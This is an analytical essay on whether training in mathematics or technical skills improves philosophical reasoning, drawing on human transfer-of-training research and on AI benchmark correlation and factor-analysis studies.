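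### One ability or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, and proposed that a single general factor contributes to performance in all of them. If such a factor were strong enough, a mathematics score would be a good predictor of every kind of reasoning.

GRE scores support a moderate version of this idea. ETS reports a correlation of 0.45 between verbal and quantitative scores and 0.49 between verbal and writing scores, but only 0.05 between quantitative and writing scores.

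A general factor alone cannot produce those three correlations. If one factor explained all the agreement, and verbal scores measured it perfectly, quantitative and writing scores should correlate at 0.45 × 0.49, or about 0.22. If verbal scores measured it imperfectly, the correlation should be even higher. The actual correlation is 0.05, so something else must be lowering it.

The most likely cause is again language. Non-citizens average about ten points more than citizens on the quantitative part and 0.6 points less on writing, so combining the two groups creates a link between good mathematics and weak English essays that may not exist within either group. Removing this effect approximately, using the published averages and spreads, gives within-group correlations of roughly 0.25 between quantitative and writing scores and about 0.56 between quantitative and verbal scores. If a single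 factor explained all three scores, the correlation between quantitative and writing scores would be at least 0.27. That is close enough to 0.25 that one factor could explain most of the pattern, but three scores are too few for a serious test of the idea.

Measurement error also weakens correlations, because luck affects each score separately. A test's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently it would rank the same people if they took it again. ETS puts it at 0.88 for the verbal part and 0.94 for the quantitative part. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which raises 0.45 to about 0.5 and 0.56 to about 0.6. A reasonable range for the correlation between mathematical and verbal ability among these applicants is therefore 0.45 to 0.6. The correlation is probably higher in the general population, where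 ability varies more than among graduate school applicants.

### Why the best are usually lopsided

With a correlation of this size, people at the very top on one ability are expected to be less exceptional on the other. If two abilities have correlation ρ, both follow a bell curve, and the relation between them is linear, then someone x standard deviations above average on the first is expected to be ρx standard deviations above average on the second. Individuals vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1−ρ²).

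About one person in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above average in mathematical ability. If the correlation between mathematical and verbal ability is ρ = 0.45, a mathematician at 3 standard deviations has an expected verbal ability 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 standard deviations above average, with a spread of √(1−0.2025), or about 0.89. The mathematician probably reads better than nine people in ten, but their expected verbal ability is still 1.65 standard deviations lower than their mathematical ability.

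The expected gap is (1−ρ)x, so it grows in proportion to x.

| Mathematical ability (standard deviations above average) | Expected verbal ability | Expected gap | Chance of being at least as exceptional verbally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 3% |

A person who is 3 standard deviations above average in mathematics has generally had nearly every advantage. Some of these advantages, such as a good memory or a good school, also help with reading, but others, such as a particular feel for numbers or a childhood spent on puzzles, help only with mathematics. People with rarer mathematical ability have had more of both kinds of advantage, but only the first kind improves their reading. This does not mean that mathematics harms reading. The same calculation applies in reverse, so a reader 3 standard deviations above average would be expected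 to be only 1.35 standard deviations above average in mathematics.

If ρ is 0.6 instead, the expected gap between mathematics and reading scores for someone 3 standard deviations above average in mathematics falls to 1.2 standard deviations, and the chance of being equally exceptional in both rises to about 7%. The best mathematicians would still usually be much less outstanding as readers.

When two abilities are only moderately correlated, some people will be excellent at one and bad at the other. Dai's examples of superb cryptographers who philosophise badly are therefore only weak evidence that philosophy requires some special ability.

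The GRE averages fit this calculation only loosely. Mathematics applicants are 0.75 standard deviations above average on the quantitative part, so ρ = 0.45 predicts a verbal lead of 0.34, which matches their actual lead. For computer science applicants, the predicted lead is 0.2 and the actual lead is zero. The formula applies to people selected only by their score, whereas applicants choose their own fields, partly by what they enjoy. The GRE also can't be used to check the case of x = 3, because its highest quantitative score is only about 1.3 standard deviations above average. The figures for the top of the range therefore assume that the relationship stays linear.

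### From students to AI systems

Reading tests are a weak measure of philosophical ability. Every verbal question on the GRE has a predetermined right answer, so a person could score 170 by following other people's arguments without ever finding a new objection. The essay is somewhat closer to philosophy, since ETS says there is "no single best way to respond". It is also the part of the test least related to mathematics, even after allowing for citizenship. If essays are the better guide to philosophy, the link between technical and philosophical ability in people may be weaker than the verbal scores suggest. But a half-hour essay on a general topic mostly shows whether someone can organise a case clearly in English.

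AI systems also differ from one another for different reasons than people do. People all learn with roughly the same kind of brain over roughly the same number of years, and a student who spends an evening on algebra can't spend it on ethics. One language model may be many times larger than another and trained on far more text in every subject, including mathematics and philosophy. This could make scores in the two subjects correlate much more strongly in models than in people, but the models themselves would have to be tested to find out.

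Developers can also create a lopsided profile on purpose. The formula above applies to someone selected from a population for an exceptional score, not to a model that became exceptional at mathematics because its developers trained it on millions of problems with checkable answers. That model's philosophy score depends on how the training affected its reasoning in general. Even in humans, finding out how practice in one subject affects performance in another requires experiments in which researchers decide who studies each subject.

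## Whether training in one subject improves reasoning in another

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind for more than a century. Before then, most educators assumed that studying a hard subject trains the whole mind. Plato wanted leading citizens to study arithmetic because he thought it made even slow students quicker, and European schools later taught Latin and Greek for similar reasons. Psychologists call this belief formal discipline. The transfer claim about AI is a version of it, with mathematics and programming in place of Latin.

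### Guessing the size of rectangles

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested formal discipline on skills narrow enough to measure exactly. In one experiment people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, and in another they judged areas for practice.

In the second experiment, each person made one or two thousand guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. Before and after this practice, they guessed the areas of a separate set of shapes, only some of which resembled the practice rectangles, without learning the answers. With one exception, people improved more on the shapes that resembled the practice rectangles. If practice had strengthened a general ability to judge size, they should have improved about equally on every shape.

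Where practice did help with a new shape, the two psychologists could identify what had carried over. A person might judge a triangle by thinking of a rectangle of about the same size, or might have learned to add a little after noticing that their guesses ran low. The psychologists concluded that practice in one task helps with another only where the two share such elements. Even judging neighbouring sizes could seem to require separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, chance could produce one gap like that, but in four of the six series the psychologists analysed, the gaps were too large or too many for chance to explain.

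The theory is hard to apply in advance because nobody has a way to list the elements of a subject. A mathematician proving a theorem and a philosopher attacking a theory of free will both draw out what follows from an assumption, and both look for counterexamples to general rules. They have less in common when the philosopher has to decide whether the assumption is believable. If the theory is right, mathematical training should improve some parts of philosophical work and not others, but only experiments can show how much the two subjects share.

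### Two years of graduate school

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, argued that psychologists had given up on formal discipline too early. They thought that people learn abstract rules and apply them widely if their field gives them plenty of practice. If so, different fields should improve different kinds of reasoning. They tested students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan as they began graduate school and again two years later. They also compared first-year students with third-year students.

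Some questions concerned statistics and research methods, often in everyday settings. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students choose the fact that would most weaken the mayor's defense. The correct answer is that crime fell by 18% over the same period in the two most similar cities nearby.

Other questions tested "if-then" reasoning. In one, an official at Manila airport must check that every passenger entering the country has been inoculated against cholera. One side of each passenger's form says whether they are entering or only in transit, and the other side lists their inoculations. The official needs to turn over the forms that say "entering" and those that list inoculations but not cholera.

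The table shows the average gain over two years for the students who took the test twice. The unit is the standard deviation of individual students' gains, calculated here from the researchers' reported test statistics.

| Field | Students | Statistics and method | If-then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Law | 77 | not significant | 0.3 |
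| Chemistry | 18 | not significant | not significant |

Verbal reasoning rose slightly in every field. The evidence for gains in if-then reasoning is weaker than the evidence for the other gains, because the comparison between first-year and third-year students showed no significant difference in any field.

Chemistry is the only exact science of the four, and its students improved at neither kind of reasoning. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to the course. In their first two years, chemistry students learn no statistics and deal mostly with causes that always produce their effects, so they rarely need the rules that the test covered. Eighteen students are too few to rule out a modest gain, but a second comparison, at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a similar result. Third-year chemists answered 34% of the statistical questions correctly, compared with 29% for first-years,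 and did slightly worse on the if-then questions. Neither difference was significant. In social, clinical and other human-centred branches of psychology, third-years answered 64% of the statistical questions correctly, compared with 41% for first-years.

Even training in formal logic may not improve reasoning on other problems. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Few people give the correct answer, A and 7. The cholera question has the same structure but is much easier. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a course in logic did not make people better at such puzzles, but brief training in how obligations work did. The logic students had learned the abstract rule without learning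 to recognise where it applied.

### A year of advanced school mathematics

English pupils can drop mathematics at 16, so researchers can compare those who continue with those who stop. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, tested pupils at five schools at the beginning and end of their first year of advanced courses. Forty-four were taking mathematics, and 38 were taking English literature without mathematics.

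The test had 32 abstract questions about "if-then" rules. Suppose the rule is "if there is a T on the card, then there is a 7". Pupils had to say whether various conclusions must follow from it:

- The card has a T, so it has a 7. This is valid, and logicians call it modus ponens.
- The card does not have a T, so it does not have a 7. This is a fallacy, because the rule leaves open what other letters go with.
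- The card has a 7, so it has a T. This is a fallacy for the same reason.
- The card does not have a 7, so it does not have a T. This is valid, and its name is modus tollens. If there had been a T, there would have been a 7.

After a year, the mathematics pupils accepted modus ponens more often (by 0.41 standard deviations) and the two fallacies less often (by 0.61 and 0.47). They also accepted modus tollens less often (by 0.45), although it is valid. Their overall agreement with standard logic rose by about half a standard deviation. The literature pupils did not change significantly on any of the four inferences.

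Attridge and Inglis suggest that the pupils had come to treat a rule as irrelevant whenever its "if" part is not given. In school mathematics, pupils mostly assume that an equation holds and work out what follows. They seldom have to reason back from a false consequence. Hardly any of this practice was labelled as logic, and only one of 929 examination questions from the period contained an explicit "if...then" sentence.

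The change is a problem for the hope that mathematics will improve philosophy, since philosophers use modus tollens all the time. For example, they use the surgeon case to argue against the rule "maximise total pleasure": the rule implies that the surgeon should kill the patient, but the surgeon should not, so the rule is wrong. Pupils who become less willing to accept this form of argument have lost something that philosophers need, at least when the subject is letters on cards. The loss seems to be real, because a second study of English pupils also found it, according to *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020). It may be temporary, though, because university mathematicians learn proof by contradiction, which depends on the same step.

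The pupils chose their own subjects, and those who chose mathematics started with higher scores on tests of intelligence and reflection. Attridge and Inglis adjusted for those scores and found that neither the starting scores nor changes in them explained the shift in reasoning. Enthusiasm for mathematics could still matter, in which case pupils who had to take the subject might learn less.

### Chess, music and memory exercises

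Studying a demanding subject could also make a person more intelligent in general, without teaching them any particular rule. This would most strongly support the transfer claim, since a more intelligent student should do better at philosophy regardless of what the two subjects have in common. Chess may be an example, since chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but the difference may exist because intelligent people are more likely to take up chess.

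Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or did memory exercises, and then took tests of other abilities. All three appeared to help, with average gains over comparison groups of 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for memory exercises.

The size of the gain depended heavily on what the comparison group did. Children who start an exciting new activity may try harder on the next test because they expect to do well, so some researchers give the comparison group a different new activity. This is called an active control group. Music training produced a gain of 0.25 compared with children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 compared with active control groups. The equivalent gains for memory exercises were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and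 the gain in that study was 0.10. Memory exercises did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 with either kind of comparison group.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report a larger analysis that also included video games and covered 21,968 participants of all ages. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before correction. It fell to zero when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

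Music researchers dispute part of this. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) put the benefit of music lessons at about zero. *Near and far transfer* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2021) reanalysed the same data and found that some active control groups had practised the skill that the final test measured. For example, one group of children practised picking out the sounds in words, and the researchers then compared them with music pupils on that same skill, which was unfair to music. After removing 21 such results and revising other parts of the analysis, Bigand and Tillmann got a gain of 0.23. *Please don't stop the music* (Román-Caballero, Vadillo and colleagues, 2022) looked only at children learning an instrument and found a gain of 0.26. According to the summary in *Cognitive enrichment through art*, reading and short-term memory improved in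 those studies, but general intelligence and mathematics did not.

The sceptics may therefore be wrong that far transfer never happens. But their critics claim gains of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and those gains did not include general intelligence, the ability that would matter most for philosophy.

These experiments fit the graduate school results better than they seem to. Medical students worked with uncertain evidence repeatedly for two years and learned rules for dealing with it, and those rules also apply to questions about mayors and police chiefs. A child who learns chess openings picks up very little that applies elsewhere. As Sala and Gobet point out, strong chess players rely on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, and that knowledge is too specific to use outside chess.

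### Practice in analysing arguments

If shared elements are what matter, the surest way to improve philosophical reasoning should be to practise it. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. The students drew maps of arguments from real philosophical texts, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". An argument map is a tree with the conclusion at the top. The reasons for the conclusion and the objections to it go below, each with its own reasons and objections underneath, and dashed boxes mark unstated premises. Students spent about five and a half hours a week on these exercises outside class, and instructors commented on every student's work.

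The researchers gave 105 seminar students and 56 other first-year students logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test at the start and end of term. Seminar students got an average of 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the others got 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as an effect of 0.71 standard deviations, which is far larger than any effect in the research on chess and music.

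The 0.71 figure overstates the seminar's benefit. The seminar students started 1.5 questions behind, so they had more room to improve, and some of their low scores were probably due to bad luck that would not have recurred. After adjusting for starting scores, the researchers estimated the benefit at 1.5 questions. They had also calculated the 0.71 using the spread of students' improvements, which is narrower than the spread of their scores. Dividing 1.5 questions by the spread of starting scores (4.1 questions) gives a benefit of a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

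The study did not assign students to the seminar at random. Many in the comparison group had wanted to join but found it full, which makes the two groups more alike, but the seminar students may still have tried harder on a test of what they had just spent a term learning. The design also cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effects of small classes and constant feedback. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and mention other recent courses in argument mapping that led to only slight gains on the same kind of test.

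The researchers also compared 15 essays from the seminar with 44 from a large introductory philosophy course, on the same readings and topics. The grader did not know which course each student had taken. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for structure, accuracy and understanding combined. Writing an essay is closer to doing philosophy than taking a multiple-choice test is, but the researchers had no essays from the start of term, so they could not rule out that the seminar had attracted better writers.

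Despite these doubts, the seminar is better evidence than the studies of mathematics or chess that teaching can improve the analysis of arguments. It also fits Prinzing and Vazquez's finding that philosophy majors improve more than other students in reading and logic. The skill had to transfer only a short way, from philosophical arguments to everyday ones. The instructors had no answer key for the philosophy and taught by pointing out faults such as a missing premise.

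### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers have had far more of this practice than first-year students. If the practice improves philosophical judgement as a whole, irrelevant details should affect their verdicts less than other people's.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order in which people read moral puzzles affects philosophers' answers less than other people's. In the best-known pair of puzzles, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, you can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the hiker. The order of the cases affected both groups' answers by about the same amount.

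Philosophers found this hard to accept, and one reply was that real experts who took their time would do better. The same two researchers tested that reply in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case. The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did.

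The order of the cases changed philosophers' ratings about as much as other participants'. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other. Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected their ratings just as much.

Wording also affected philosophers' choices. Participants chose between saving some of the people in danger for certain and taking a gamble that would save all or none of them. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would "be saved", and 79% chose it when equivalent options described how many would "die". Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes that later research has confirmed the order effects.

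The shift in the Switch ratings might be defensible as a kind of learning. Push makes it vivid that saving the five means killing someone, and a thoughtful person could then judge Switch more harshly. People who read Switch first rated it before reading Push, and some might have changed their rating if asked again. This defence is less convincing for the effect of wording on responses to the gambles, because the second description adds no new consideration.

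The results are evidence against the idea that philosophers have especially reliable intuitions about cases. They are much weaker evidence against philosophers' skill with arguments, which the experiment hardly tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on a test of reflection, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers did. Judgements about general principles were also more stable in the second study. In 2012, the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, but in the follow-up it made no significant difference (59% against 62%).

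Philosophical expertise therefore seems to consist of several skills that training affects differently. Philosophers regularly get feedback on their arguments from colleagues and referees, who point out gaps. But nobody can show them that their verdict on Push was wrong, so practice is unlikely to have made such verdicts much more stable.

### What to expect of an AI system

If AI systems learned as people do, training one on mathematics would improve its philosophical reasoning slightly and unevenly. It should get better at drawing out the consequences of an assumption and at spotting some invalid steps, but almost no better at deciding which premises to believe or at giving consistent verdicts on imagined cases. Training it on arguments, with comments from competent readers, should help considerably more. Some kinds of technical practice might even make its reasoning worse, as studying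 mathematics at school seems to have made students worse at modus tollens.

One reason to doubt this forecast is that language models train on vastly more material than any student. The children in the chess and music experiments had lessons for a limited time, and Lehman and colleagues complained that the pessimists had never studied people immersed in a field with many chances to apply its rules. The habits that help across the huge number of problems in a model's training may be general ones, such as checking each step, and the model could then apply them to the philosophy it learned in pretraining. But extensive practice does not guarantee general skill, since chess masters have an enormous amount of it and gain mostly knowledge of chess.

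The other reason is that one network learns every subject. When developers train a model on mathematics, they adjust many of the same numbers it uses to write about ethics, so its philosophical reasoning can change even if nobody intends it to. This training could spread a useful habit much further than a class would in a student, who has to notice that a rule learned there applies to an argument elsewhere. It could equally spread a bad habit, such as treating every question as if it had a single short answer, or overwrite something the model had learned from philosophical texts.

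## How closely AI scores on different tests move together

If one network learns every subject, a model that does well on one test should usually do well on others. Epoch AI checked this for 15 benchmarks, chosen so that at least five models had taken both tests in every pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different ones. (One paragraph on its website has these last two figures the wrong way round. The newsletter version, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, has them in the right order.)

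These correlations are higher than the 0.45 to 0.6 between mathematical and verbal ability among graduate school applicants. A model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test would. This is good evidence that AI systems strong in one technical skill tend to be strong in others, but none of the four categories is philosophy.

### Old and new models in one table

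Epoch warns that its figures depend heavily on which models took each test. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. An example with eight invented models shows how large this effect can be.

| Invented model | Mathematics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Old 2 | 12 | 18 |
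| Old 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Old 4 | 16 | 15 |
| New 1 | 70 | 74 |
| New 2 | 75 | 85 |
| New 3 | 80 | 70 |
| New 4 | 85 | 80 |

The rank correlation is exactly zero among the four old models and also among the four new ones. Among all eight it is 0.76, because every new model beats every old one on both tests. Someone choosing between two of the new models would learn nothing about their philosophy scores from their mathematics scores, even though the overall correlation is slightly higher than Epoch's.

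Comparing only models from the same period removes most of this effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with two mathematics tests, a coding test and a general knowledge test. The average correlation between tests was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, so scores can agree closely even when the models were released within about a year of each other. The correlation was 0.73 among seven models from the next six months, and 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards, when the first models with a thinking mode appeared.

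If the fall is real, training models to reason at length may have made them more uneven in their abilities. But four models are far too few to establish that, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Newer models also score close to the maximum on some of these tests, so the differences between them are small and chance accounts for a larger share of them.

### How a general factor comes out of a table

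Researchers can also ask how few underlying quantities would account for a whole table of scores. The simplest method, principal component analysis, works like this:

1. Write the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
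3. Give each test a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the spread of the totals just by doubling the weights. Choose the weights that make the totals differ as much as possible between models. These totals are the first component.
4. Find the weighted total with the next largest spread that has no correlation with the first. This is the second component. Continue in the same way for the rest.

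Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each rescaled test has a variance of 1 and K tests have a total variance of K. A component's share is its variance divided by K. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is r + (1 − r)/K. For four tests that correlate at 0.90, this gives 92.5%, close to the 92% Krakauer found for the models of 2023 and early 2024.

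The first principal component can account for most of the variance in test scores even when one test correlates only weakly with the others. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.8, and that philosophy scores correlate at only 0.4 with each of them. The first component then accounts for 70% of the variance, with weights of 0.63 for mathematics, 0.63 for coding and 0.46 for philosophy. Because all the weights are positive, it looks like a measure of general ability. The second component accounts for another 24%, with weights of 0.89 for philosophy and −0.33 for each of the others. Models score high on it if they are better at philosophy than their technical scores would predict. Someone who saw only the 70% figure would probably overestimate how well mathematics scores predict philosophy scores.

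The smaller components may be noise. To check, researchers generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components larger than those in the random tables.

Factor analysis treats each test score as a hidden factor times a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. With a single factor, the correlation between two rescaled tests should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72. If the predicted correlations fit the data badly, researchers try more factors. Factor analysis cannot show that a factor is a real ability inside the AI system, because the factor may only summarize scores that rise together for several unrelated reasons.

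### One factor, two or three

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied how 591 models from the public site Hugging Face, most of them small, scored on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people. A mathematics score had the highest loading on this factor, at 0.96. Ilić's first version of the study reported only this general factor, and the later version adds a weaker factor shared by the tests of knowledge and reading.

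In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Mathematics problems loaded on reasoning, while summarising articles and answering questions about a passage loaded on comprehension. Reasoning and comprehension correlated at 0.51, much like mathematical and verbal ability in graduate school applicants. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), so the same training may help one ability and harm another. Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, though a second statistical method produced much the same grouping.

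Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found one large component, which accounted for about half the variance in scores, and a possible second one, which was barely larger than chance would produce. The second separated tasks in which a model operates software over many steps from tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models of the time were relatively good at the software tasks and weak at vision and very hard mathematics.

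Epoch's analysis gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark tables would look almost the same in both worlds. The analysis treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

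The difference matters a great deal for philosophy. Companies have little reason to pay for philosophical skill, so if the correlation is contingent, that skill could stay low while others rise. To test the two explanations, the author suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for correlate with scores on the rest. A good test of philosophical argument would be a natural choice.

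The studies disagree less than they seem to, because three correlated factors could still reflect a single general factor. The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival method, attribute the remaining disagreement to studies using different models and to tests covering too little. They point out that an ability can produce a factor only if models differ in it. If every model of a generation were equally poor at judging premises, no factor analysis of that generation would reveal the weakness.

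Epoch nevertheless puts the single dimension to practical use in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and gives a model a higher score for doing well on harder ones. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from them. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale shifts as developers release new models and benchmarks, and that one number predicts too little about performance on any particular task.

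### Rating the questions

The rival method starts by rating the questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduces 18 scales for how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A language model rates every question on each scale, from 0 to 5 and above. A puzzle about what follows from statements like "all A are B" and "no C are D" might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds. If a story asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while Sally was away, it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

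The researchers then measure a model's level on each scale separately. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* explains that they use only the questions for which every other demand is lower than the one they are measuring. They fit a curve to the model's success rate as that demand rises, and define the model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a 4 in logic and a 2 in understanding other minds should usually fail a question that demands a 4 in understanding other minds, however good its logic is.

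Zhou and colleagues drew up such profiles for 15 models, using about 16,000 questions. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better in logic and arithmetic, as expected, but also in forming abstractions and, to the researchers' surprise, in understanding other minds. This is only a hint that reasoning training helps beyond technical subjects, because the gains may come from writing more rather than from the training, and the most advanced model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

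The profiles are somewhat useful for prediction. A predictor using the demand ratings was tested on kinds of task it had not seen. Its score for separating the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong was between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Strong and weak points of one model

Even when scores on different tests are highly correlated, a model can be much stronger in some abilities than in others. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult in all ten.

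| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability on the list, so GPT-4 never ranks above it. Yet GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Similarly, the ranking claim could be true for philosophy even if the expertise claim is false.

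The table doesn't include philosophy, so it can't show whether this happens. The equal weighting is also debatable, and both models are now well behind the best. Memory is a poor guide to philosophical ability, because a model's inability to store what it learns depends largely on how engineers build it. For evidence closer to philosophy, we need tasks that require reasoning but whose results can't be checked quickly.

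### Tasks that depend on judgement

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. According to METR's summary of the results in its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or rewriting an existing program. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

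This pattern is expected if training depends on automatic checks. But strategic judgement was measured together with stealth and dealing with opponents, which matter little in philosophy, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakness applies to philosophical reasoning.

The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) show a less clear pattern. The company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If success depended only on whether work can be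 checked automatically, the agents should have done better at writing code than at communication and analysis.

These rates aren't directly comparable across kinds of work, though, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may give agents easy analysis and difficult code. OpenAI itself warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

OpenAI researchers' comments about the agents support METR's conclusion more directly. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited the company's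 coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. People may be biased when they compare themselves with a machine, but one interviewee had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that shows in more detail how judgement can fail. The experimenters gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor data. AI tools that the agents used to review their drafts found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents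 responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

That last failure would be serious in philosophy, where a good objection should often make the author give up the argument or rebuild it. An agent could be excellent at finding objections and still write bad philosophy if it only mentions them. But the experiment had only two cases. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

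### Philosophy in the broad exams

Some large test collections contain philosophy questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, has a philosophy section, and Zhou and colleagues used 402 philosophy questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Humanity's Last Exam, a still harder exam from 2025, also draws on many academic fields. But all three use questions with predetermined answers, so they can cover what Kant thought makes an action right but not the open question of what does make an action right.

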